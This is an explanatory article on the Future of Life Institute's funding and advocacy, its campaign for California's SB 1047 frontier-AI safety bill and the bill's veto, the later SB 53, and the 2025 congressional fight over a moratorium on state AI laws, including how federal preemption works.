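# The Future of Life Institute's support for California's SB 1047 and its opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

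## The Future of Life Institute, state AI laws and federal preemption

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, mainly those from advanced artificial intelligence. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in 2014 with three colleagues. It became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months, which the laboratories did not do.

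FLI has since taken part in several disputes over who may regulate AI in the United States, most of them about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2024 it campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 it joined the opposition to a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike. It has also opposed later attempts to override those laws, including an executive order of December 2025.

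### Money, staff and lobbying

Elon Musk funded FLI's first program of research grants. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave far more in 2021. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a compilation of the group's tax filings, lists contributions of $670.5 million for that year and about $482,000 for the year before, so Buterin's gift must account for nearly all of the increase. FLI kept little of it. The filings show that it lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022, when it also granted $372.7 million to other organizations.

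FLI held net assets of only $4.3 million at the end of 2025, but this figure greatly understates the resources available to it. According to the audited Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for that year, one donor supplied 99% of its revenue, and $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director. The accounts do not identify the source of Lightcone's money. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment and attributes most of the 2025 budget to funds that function as an endowment. Most likely, FLI still relies mainly on Buterin's money, which it now receives through Lightcone.

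FLI calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It takes no money from governments, Big Tech or any AI company, including Musk's. One past donor, Jaan Tallinn, sits on its five-member board and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. This kind of backing lets FLI take positions that would frighten off corporate sponsors. FLI also doesn't need to win over members or a broad base of donors, so a small staff and five directors decide its positions.

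FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from $17.4 million in 2024. More than half of the 2025 total, $26.7 million, went to grants. FLI spent another $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5.0 million on personnel.

FLI's registered federal lobbying is small compared with total spending on AI lobbying in Washington. FLI's filings report about $450,000 in lobbying through the law firm Dentons up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which draws on federal lobbying disclosures. In February 2026 FLI hired a second firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Even if the whole Dentons total had fallen in that year, it would have been about a third of one percent of that amount.

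The companies on the other side also spend heavily in Sacramento. Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying over technology, as Route Fifty (2026) reported from an analysis by the California newsroom CalMatters. (CalMatters is not a disinterested source here: the Future of Life Institute's *CalMatters* (2025) page records a $350,000 grant to it, partly for tools that track lobbying by AI companies.)

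Lobbying disclosures are a narrow measure of influence, though. Federal disclosures cover paid contact with officials and the preparation for it, but not advertising, open letters or grants to allied groups. FLI's media and outreach budget for 2025 was about thirteen times the Dentons total. The accounts do not break that budget down by campaign, so they don't show what FLI spent on any one bill.

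The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has more than 35 full-time staff, according to its *Michael Kleinman Reacts to Breakthrough AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Kleinman leads FLI's US policy work. Tegmark is president, Aguirre is executive director, Mark Brakel is director of policy, and Jason Van Beek runs government affairs.

### What FLI wants from regulation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opposes the development of AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including extreme concentration of power. It favors AI that solves "real human problems", according to its June 2024 newsletter, *California Pushes for AI Legislation*. On its policy page, FLI argues that countries should work towards an international framework for governing advanced AI because the dangers will not stop at borders.

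The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not trust companies to police themselves. After Newsom's veto, its *Statement Veto of SB 1047* (2024) called for legislation "at the state, federal, and global levels" to hold Big Tech to the promises it had already made. So FLI has never presented state law as the end goal of AI regulation. In its June 2024 newsletter, it valued the California bill partly because it could set a national precedent in a state that is home to many of the biggest AI companies.

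### Why states legislate on AI

Congress has passed no general AI law. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page discussion draft of such a law. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) called it the most significant bipartisan effort so far and noted that neither chamber's leadership backed it.

State legislators cite this inaction as a reason to act themselves. The office of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, argued on its California State Senate page that with Congress "paralyzed", California had an indispensable role to play. Party politics also encourages state action, since Democrats hold a supermajority in the California legislature and the Trump administration is hostile to AI regulation. Route Fifty counted more than 50 AI regulation bills in the legislative session that opened in December 2024.

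States legislate on AI partly because Congress is deadlocked and partly because AI affects many areas that states already regulated. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), cites a count of 107 laws relating directly to AI that 41 states passed in 2024. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the other laws set up study bodies or funded research and regulated almost no one. Only Colorado passed a broad law with heavy duties for developers, covering systems that help make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care. In 2025, several states also introduced or enacted bills aimed specifically at chatbots, according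 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

Fu and Phillips-Robins start from the economic principle that an issue should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. By that test, states have a good claim to regulate AI in mortgage lending or self-driving cars, where local conditions differ and local regulators have experience. Their claim is weaker for the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, because these models are expensive to build, cheap to serve to each additional customer, and much the same in every state. Bullock (2025) takes a similar view in *AI Federalism*, writing that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models.

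Supporters of early federal preemption usually argue that it would prevent a "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company must obey at the same time. In early September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the threat of a patchwork of laws on model development was plausible but had not yet materialized. Later that month, California enacted SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. Bullock considers the worry about state overregulation legitimate but speculative, comparable to worries about existential risk from future AI. He does see one serious reason to preempt before any damage has happened, which is that premature rules can lock a technology into a bad path.

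### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". If a valid federal statute conflicts with a state law, judges must apply the federal statute. To be valid, the statute must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. For AI, the obvious candidate is the power to regulate commerce between the states.

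Congress sometimes states in a statute that it displaces state law, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". When a statute contains no such statement, a court has to infer what Congress intended. Under field preemption, the court concludes that federal regulation is so pervasive that Congress left no room for state law. The preempted field is usually narrower than the whole technology. Bullock recounts that courts held that the Atomic Energy Act displaced state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants and those with radiological motives, but that many other state laws on nuclear plants survived. Conflict preemption, which does not require pervasive federal regulation, applies where a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or where the state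 law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Federal laws also differ in how much they let states do afterwards. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. A ceiling forbids states to go further than the federal standard. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a far weaker national labeling standard that no state could exceed. Congress can also mix the two. When it overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967, it let only California seek a waiver to keep stricter ones.

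A moratorium is express preemption in form, since Congress has to write the ban into a statute, but it removes state rules without replacing them. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically put a substantive federal rule in place of the state laws it displaced.

Congress typically sets federal rules in the areas where it preempts state law, but not always. The Airline Deregulation Act cut federal regulation in the same areas it closed to the states, and Bullock considers that sensible. Congress had decades of experience with air travel by then, and it barred the states from only one well-understood category of rules. State laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses stayed in force. Bullock says the 2025 AI proposal was unprecedented in combining enormous breadth with no federal policy at all.

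The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not simply order states to stop legislating on a subject. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that there must be a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved. In the leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. It is debatable how much this threatens an AI moratorium. In the same opinion, the Court treated the airline act as valid because, in substance, it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. A moratorium's defenders could argue that it gives AI companies a similar right.

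### An example: chatbots that must disclose they are machines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Newsom approved in October 2025, is a law of this kind. It covers "companion chatbots". Operators must clearly notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must repeat the reminder every three hours for users they know to be minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

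Suppose Congress now passes a law that requires one notice at the start of each conversation and does not mention state law. California's law would probably survive, because an operator can obey both by giving the federal notice and then the reminders. The operator might still argue that Congress wanted a single uniform notice and that the reminders defeat this purpose, and a court would have to decide. If the federal law prohibited any notice after the first, the two laws would clearly conflict. Field preemption would require a much larger federal scheme, such as an agency that licensed chatbots and prescribed their disclosures in detail. Express preemption leaves less to infer, because Congress adds a sentence barring state requirements on chatbot disclosure, and the dispute is then over what that sentence covers.

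Congress could also settle the matter by making the single notice either a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they can't. With a floor, users everywhere would get the notice, and Californian teenagers would keep their three-hourly reminders. With a ceiling, the reminders would end, but everyone would still get the notice, which would be a gain for users in states with no chatbot law. The right to sue may also be lost under a ceiling, unless Congress preserves it. Congress could leave enforcement to the states, as it did with nutrition labels, where states could enforce the federal rules but not change them.

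Under a moratorium, no federal law would require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, and California could not enforce its own requirement. An operator could let users believe they are talking to a person unless some other law prevented it. A general ban on deceptive business practices might, and the 2025 proposal later exempted "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI. But a prosecutor or plaintiff would then have to prove deception case by case, whereas SB 243 requires the notice in advance.

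### Why defend the states?

It is not obvious why FLI defends states' power to regulate AI. The group wants national and international rules, and the case for federal control is strongest for the models that worry it most.

The Future of Life Institute defends state AI laws on the grounds that the alternative has been no regulation. In Kleinman's statement of October 2025, it said that states led by both parties would have no choice but to keep "filling the void" until there are strong federal safety standards. By this reasoning, a good enough federal law would end its defense of state power.

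The history of preemption suggests a more tactical reason. Carmakers opposed California's first emissions limits in the 1960s, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider limits of their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from such episodes that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. If AI follows the same course, state laws would push AI companies to accept a federal one, and a moratorium on state laws would remove that pressure before Congress had written anything.

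Both reasons support opposing a moratorium on state AI laws. They could lead to different positions on a federal law that set real but modest rules and barred states from going further. A group that only wanted the regulatory gap filled might accept such a law, while a group that valued the states as leverage might refuse it.

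## SB 1047: the California bill, the campaign and the veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. FLI backed the bill but did not sponsor it. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that helps write a bill and lobbies for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice.

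The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. (A press release from Senator Wiener's office that day, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the count as 49 to 15, and some news reports repeated it.) The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

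### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, created a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

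Take three invented models:

- **Model A** takes 2×10^26 operations and costs $180 million to train. It passes both tests, so the bill covers it.
- **Model B** takes just as many operations, but its developer trains it later on cheaper chips for $70 million. The bill does not cover it, even if it is as capable as Model A.
- **Model C** is a version of Model A that another company fine-tunes with 4×10^25 operations for $30 million. The bill covers it, and the second company takes on all the duties of a developer.

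If the second company had spent only $2 million on fine-tuning, it would have had no such duties.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for "critical harm" and manage the risk. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to assess what the model could do and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.

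SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

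The bill would have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state Attorney General. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for taking their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even concerns about a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

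The Attorney General could seek the largest fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could be up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for a later violation. For Model A that would be $18 million and then $54 million. A developer that neglected its protocol without causing such harm or threat faced no such fine, but a court could order it to comply.

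### What the amendments removed

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The June text, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. It also created a Frontier Model Division, a new state body that would accredit auditors, issue guidance and charge fees. The August amendments removed both the division and the criminal penalties, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* adds that the bill no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model among the remedies a court could order.

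The standard of care also became weaker. In June, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final version required the developer only to take "reasonable care". The AI developer Anthropic had proposed several of the August changes and became more supportive once Wiener made them, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI remained opposed.

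### What FLI did

FLI had registered its support by 2 April 2024, when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists FLI among 38 supporters besides the sponsors and quotes its letter at length. FLI wanted a stricter bill and asked Wiener to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, to count property damage from weapons of mass destruction, and to limit private donors' influence on CalCompute, a public computing cluster to be planned under the bill. It also asked for audits by the state or certified outsiders, because Big Tech companies "should not be grading their own homework".

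Of these requests, only the one for audits clearly succeeded, although the bill did not require the state to certify the auditors. FLI may deserve some credit, since the Senate committee quoted FLI's letter when it suggested mandatory audits, and the Assembly's privacy committee added them to the bill in June. But the Senate committee had its own concerns about oversight, so the change might well have happened anyway.

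FLI is not on the list of supporters for the June hearing. Most likely it had not written to that committee, since it was promoting the bill again five weeks later. On 23 July it released a poll in which 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In that release, the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), Aguirre alleged a "massive, ongoing disinformation effort" by people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation.

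In August FLI published an explainer, *SB 1047*, which is undated but cites the bill text of the 19th. It is mostly a sober summary, but it offers as reassurance that "companies get to write their own protocols", which shows how far FLI had moved since April. After the bill passed, FLI paid for a full-page advertisement urging Newsom to "Protect the public. Protect innovation." and sign. In late September FLI asked its newsletter readers to act, and Aguirre argued for the bill in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. FLI also made two videos about the bill's supporters. On 30 September it published a statement condemning the veto.

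FLI also funded one of the bill's sponsors, Encode Justice, which was later renamed Encode. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) page records a $250,000 grant to the group for general support, and its *2024 Grants* page lists the grant among that year's awards. The money was not designated for a particular bill and may have come after the veto, but FLI and Encode were still not wholly independent of each other.

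### Three polls and a rival

FLI cited 59% support in July, 77% in August and 80% after the veto. The figures come from three polls that differed in their questions and in the groups surveyed, so they don't show that support grew.

The first figure comes from the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors AI regulation. The questionnaire described the bill and gave arguments from both sides. The second comes from the *California Likely Voter Survey* by the polling firm David Binder Research. YouGov produced the third for one of the bill's backers, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The AI Policy Institute also ran a poll with an economist who opposed the bill, and reported it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

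| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | California voters | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with both sides' arguments | 59% for, 20% against |
| *California Likely Voter Survey* | Likely November 2024 voters in California | A description of a proposal for AI safety rules | 77% for, 55% strongly |
| Economic Security Project Action | Registered voters nationwide | Whether Newsom should sign the bill | 80% for |
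| AI Policy Institute, with an opponent | California voters | The bill, including its new state board, with both sides' arguments | 62% for, 25% against |
| Rival survey, August 2024 | Likely voters in California | Information about the proposed law | 28% for, 46% against |

The rival survey also reported that Californians wanted the federal government, not their state, to set AI policy. In *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, the journalist Lovely (2024) dismissed the survey as a push poll, one that uses loaded wording to steer the answers.

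The joint poll is the best evidence because an opponent of the bill helped write it. It suggests that most Californians liked the bill once they had heard a fair account of it. The 80% figure is the least useful for judging a California governor's decision, because most of the respondents could not vote for him. The *California Likely Voter Survey* also reported that the vast majority of voters considered state action on AI safety a very high priority. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them, which would help explain how two surveys of the same state could produce opposite results.

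### Did the bill only enforce existing promises?

After the veto, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* that the bill "simply aimed" to hold the largest companies to voluntary commitments they had already made. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and protect unreleased models against theft. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and to help outsiders report security flaws. The Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that these companies had already agreed to "similar safeguards".

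However, the companies had not promised that they could be sued if their models helped cause a disaster. The commitments that the committee quoted also do not include a shutdown capability, a yearly compliance audit, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, or customer checks by cloud companies. The bill would have bound any developer above the thresholds, including those that had made no commitments. The trade associations called the bill "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments".

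Aguirre's claim is fair for safety testing and security, but wrong for the bill as a whole. FLI itself had asked in April for audits, which went beyond those promises.

### The main objections

The sharpest dispute was over open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for the trade associations, argued that developers could not build a shutdown switch into copies they had given away. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the wording was unclear and limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not pose unreasonable risks, and the bill's definition of modification included the removal of safeguards. A company can detect misuse and cut off a customer when it runs a model on its own servers, but not once it has published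 the model. The bill would therefore have placed a heavier burden on open releases, and its supporters needed to justify that burden for the most dangerous models rather than deny it.

Opponents also warned that the bill would hurt startups. Wiener pointed to the $100 million threshold, which no regulator could lower. That is a good answer on direct duties, since very few startups spend that much on training one model. The indirect effects are harder to dismiss, because many small companies build on open models from large ones and would lose out if the bill discouraged those releases. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued instead that the bill would entrench the biggest developers by treating models built on existing ones more leniently than new ones.

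The Chamber of Commerce thought that liability for misuse should fall on the user who intended the harm. The final bill limited developers' liability for misuse. It required reasonable care and excluded harm from other software if the model had not materially contributed. The Assembly committee had found an earlier draft too lenient in one respect, because it exempted harms that would be about as easy to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that this draft might not have covered a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The final bill still made developers responsible for some of what other people did with their models. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Chamber of Progress called the dangers "speculative fiction". The Senate committee replied that the heads of leading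 AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

The trade associations' last major complaint was that size is a poor measure of danger. They argued that small models could be riskier than large ones and that any threshold would soon be out of date. Wiener replied that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. The largest models at the time had used only about 10^25 operations, so the bill required testing just beyond the range that developers already knew. The agency could revise the operation counts, which partly addressed the complaint about obsolescence. But it could not change the cost threshold, so as training became cheaper, more models like Model B would have fallen outside the bill.

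AI researchers were divided too. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford published a criticism of the bill. Bengio (2024) replied in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step".

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for the veto. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

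These reasons are in tension. If small models are also dangerous, that is a reason to cover more models, not to leave the large ones uncovered. Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The second reason is more coherent, since a law could regulate risky uses instead of models. But such a law would do little about models used in ways their developers never intended, which worried the bill's supporters most.

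Newsom rejected the idea that California should leave AI regulation to Washington. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on evidence. He also announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li was one of the group's leaders.

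FLI blamed lobbying for the veto in its next newsletter, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*. OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune, and Lovely reported in August that Silicon Valley was pressing Newsom hard to oppose it. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) noted that he also faced opposition within his own party from Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. Newsom's argument about small models closely matches the one the trade associations made in April.

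That still doesn't prove that he gave in to pressure. A governor can repeat an industry's argument because he finds it convincing, and by his own count Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, though those bills dealt with narrower risks, so signing them probably did less harm to his relations with the large developers. The evidence shows that opponents had access to Newsom and that he used one of their arguments, but not what he would have done without them.

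### SB 53, a year later

Soon after the veto, AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) predicted that Newsom's decision could lead to "more pragmatic" safety policies. Something like that happened in 2025, when Newsom's expert group published its report and Wiener drew on its work for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the cost test with a revenue test, so the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents, generally within 15 days instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. It revived the plan for CalCompute, which Economic Security Project welcomed as a way to broaden access to computing power.

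SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability, annual outside audits and checks on cloud customers. It also omits the core of SB 1047, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $18 million for a first violation involving Model A. Senator Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" the companies' voluntary commitments, a description that fits it much better than it fit SB 1047.

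FLI still welcomed the weaker law. In a statement for the institute on 3 October 2025, Kleinman called the signing "a landmark moment" but added that more work remained. He also noted that the US Senate had voted that summer against stopping states from passing such laws.

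## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill

On 11 May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws. FLI joined a very broad coalition against it. The attempt ended in the early hours of 1 July with the vote Kleinman mentioned, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of the moratorium.

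FLI had a stake in the outcome. Under the House text, California could have passed SB 53 later that year or revived SB 1047, but it could not have enforced either one.

### What section 43201(c) barred

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) provided that for ten years no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter on the vote, *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), described this as a ban on states passing AI laws, which is not quite right. States could still have passed AI laws, but the ban on enforcement also covered laws already in force, so it was broader than a ban on new ones.

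The bill's definitions were very broad. It defined an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI. It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that materially influences a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. A bank's decades-old credit-scoring formula would qualify. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought that even Texas's general privacy law might be preempted, because it lets people opt out of automated profiling.

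States could still enforce laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or sped up permits for it. They could also enforce "generally applicable" laws, but only if these treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions. The text that the House passed, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), narrowed the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and added an exemption for any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

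The exemption for general laws was badly drafted. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opponents' brief from the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that it preserved none of them, because AI usually replaces a person, not another machine, so there would often be no comparable system to treat in the same way. By that logic, a self-driving car could ignore state speed limits. This is far-fetched, since a court would be unlikely to conclude that Congress had abolished speed limits for such cars without mentioning them. More likely, the exemption would have led to a long series of lawsuits over which general laws still applied.

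### The case for a ban without a federal standard

The advocacy group Alliance for the Future (2025) argued for the moratorium in a letter to Senate leaders on 28 May. It pointed to more than a thousand AI bills pending in the states and warned that developers would face conflicting rules in every jurisdiction. The group said a moratorium would give Congress "breathing room" to write national standards and would help the United States compete abroad. Executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had asked Congress that month for fewer and simpler rules, according to Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025).

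The worry about a patchwork has some merit. Even Haykel, who opposed the moratorium, conceded that preemption could spare smaller companies high compliance costs. But the number of pending bills, about a thousand, is a poor measure of the problem, because most bills never become law and most of the AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow. The Alliance's letter did not name any two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time. It also described the proposal as a pause on new AI-specific laws, although the text covered existing ones too.

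The argument that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a national standard is weaker. Nothing in the section required Congress to write one, and AI companies would have had little reason to press for it before 2035. Forty state attorneys general objected that the bill offered no regulatory scheme to replace the laws it blocked. The ban might also have lasted longer than ten years. Congress first barred states from taxing internet access in 1998, for three years, and made that ban permanent in 2016.

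Supporters' argument about China depends on how much state laws would slow American developers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's chief Senate advocate, said on the Senate floor that "Communist China" hated the five-year version he had negotiated, but he offered no evidence that state laws were holding companies back. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Anthropic, one of the American developers competing with China, lobbied against the moratorium and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized it in the *New York Times*. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders agreed that the country had to beat China but thought it would fail if it sacrificed people's health and safety.

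The reference to interstate commerce gave supporters their strongest legal argument, since AI products cross state lines and Congress may regulate such trade. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the section barred state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule. That alone is not a defect, because express preemption does not require a conflict. *Murphy* raised the harder legal question of whether Congress had regulated private companies or had only ordered states not to regulate them.

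### How the Senate changed the moratorium

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, the moratorium was subject to the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary provisions out of a reconciliation bill. The moratorium itself neither raised nor spent money, although the House had placed it beside $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The Senate's parliamentarian then advises on whether it breaks the rule, and keeping it in against her advice normally takes 60 votes.

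The 5 June text from Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding under BEAD, the federal broadband grant program. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Transformer that the new money was a "fig leaf" and that the parliamentarian would probably reject the provision anyway. Instead, Axios (2025) reported that by 23 June she had approved a version that called the ban a "temporary pause". On 27 June she ruled that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States.

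Senators still disagreed about how much money a state could lose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz's first version put the whole $42 billion program at risk, while his revision put only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure at risk. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the revised text still threatened all $42 billion.

The wording of the later five-year version shows how both sides could have a point. A state had to pause its AI laws only if it accepted some of the new $500 million. But if the state then broke the pause, federal officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit this to the new money. An even split of the fund would have given each state about $10 million, and accepting it might have put at risk a broadband grant worth hundreds of millions.

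This change made the provision more likely to survive the Byrd rule, but it also undercut the main argument for the moratorium. Supporters wanted to replace the patchwork of state laws with one set of rules for the whole country, but California could have turned down the money and kept regulating.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, agreed on a compromise with Cruz on Sunday 29 June. It cut the pause to five years and named several kinds of law that states could still enforce, including those on children's online safety and on a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

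| Version | Length | States affected | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee text, 11 May | 10 years | All | The House narrowed it |
| House-passed text, 22 May | 10 years | All, for AI in interstate commerce | The Senate replaced it |
| Senate section 40012, June | 10 years | Those taking the new BEAD money | The Senate struck it on 1 July |
| Blackburn–Cruz amendment, 29 June | 5 years | Those taking the new BEAD money | Cruz withdrew it |

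### Would the ELVIS Act have survived?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people, especially musicians, against unauthorized use of their voice and likeness. Legislators wrote it in response to AI tools that imitate performers. It probably would not have counted as a general law under the House's test, because it was aimed mainly at AI.

The compromise was supposed to rescue the ELVIS Act. It added laws protecting a person's voice and likeness to the list of exempt general laws, but only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the Act would probably fail this test too, because AI companies bear almost all of its effects. They thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law, partly because common law is so general that it would rarely burden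 AI disproportionately.

Defenders of the deal thought critics were misreading it. According to the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the new wording only gave examples of general laws that were already exempt. That does not help the ELVIS Act much, because the act might not count as a general law. Tennessee's surest way to keep enforcing it would have been to refuse the new money.

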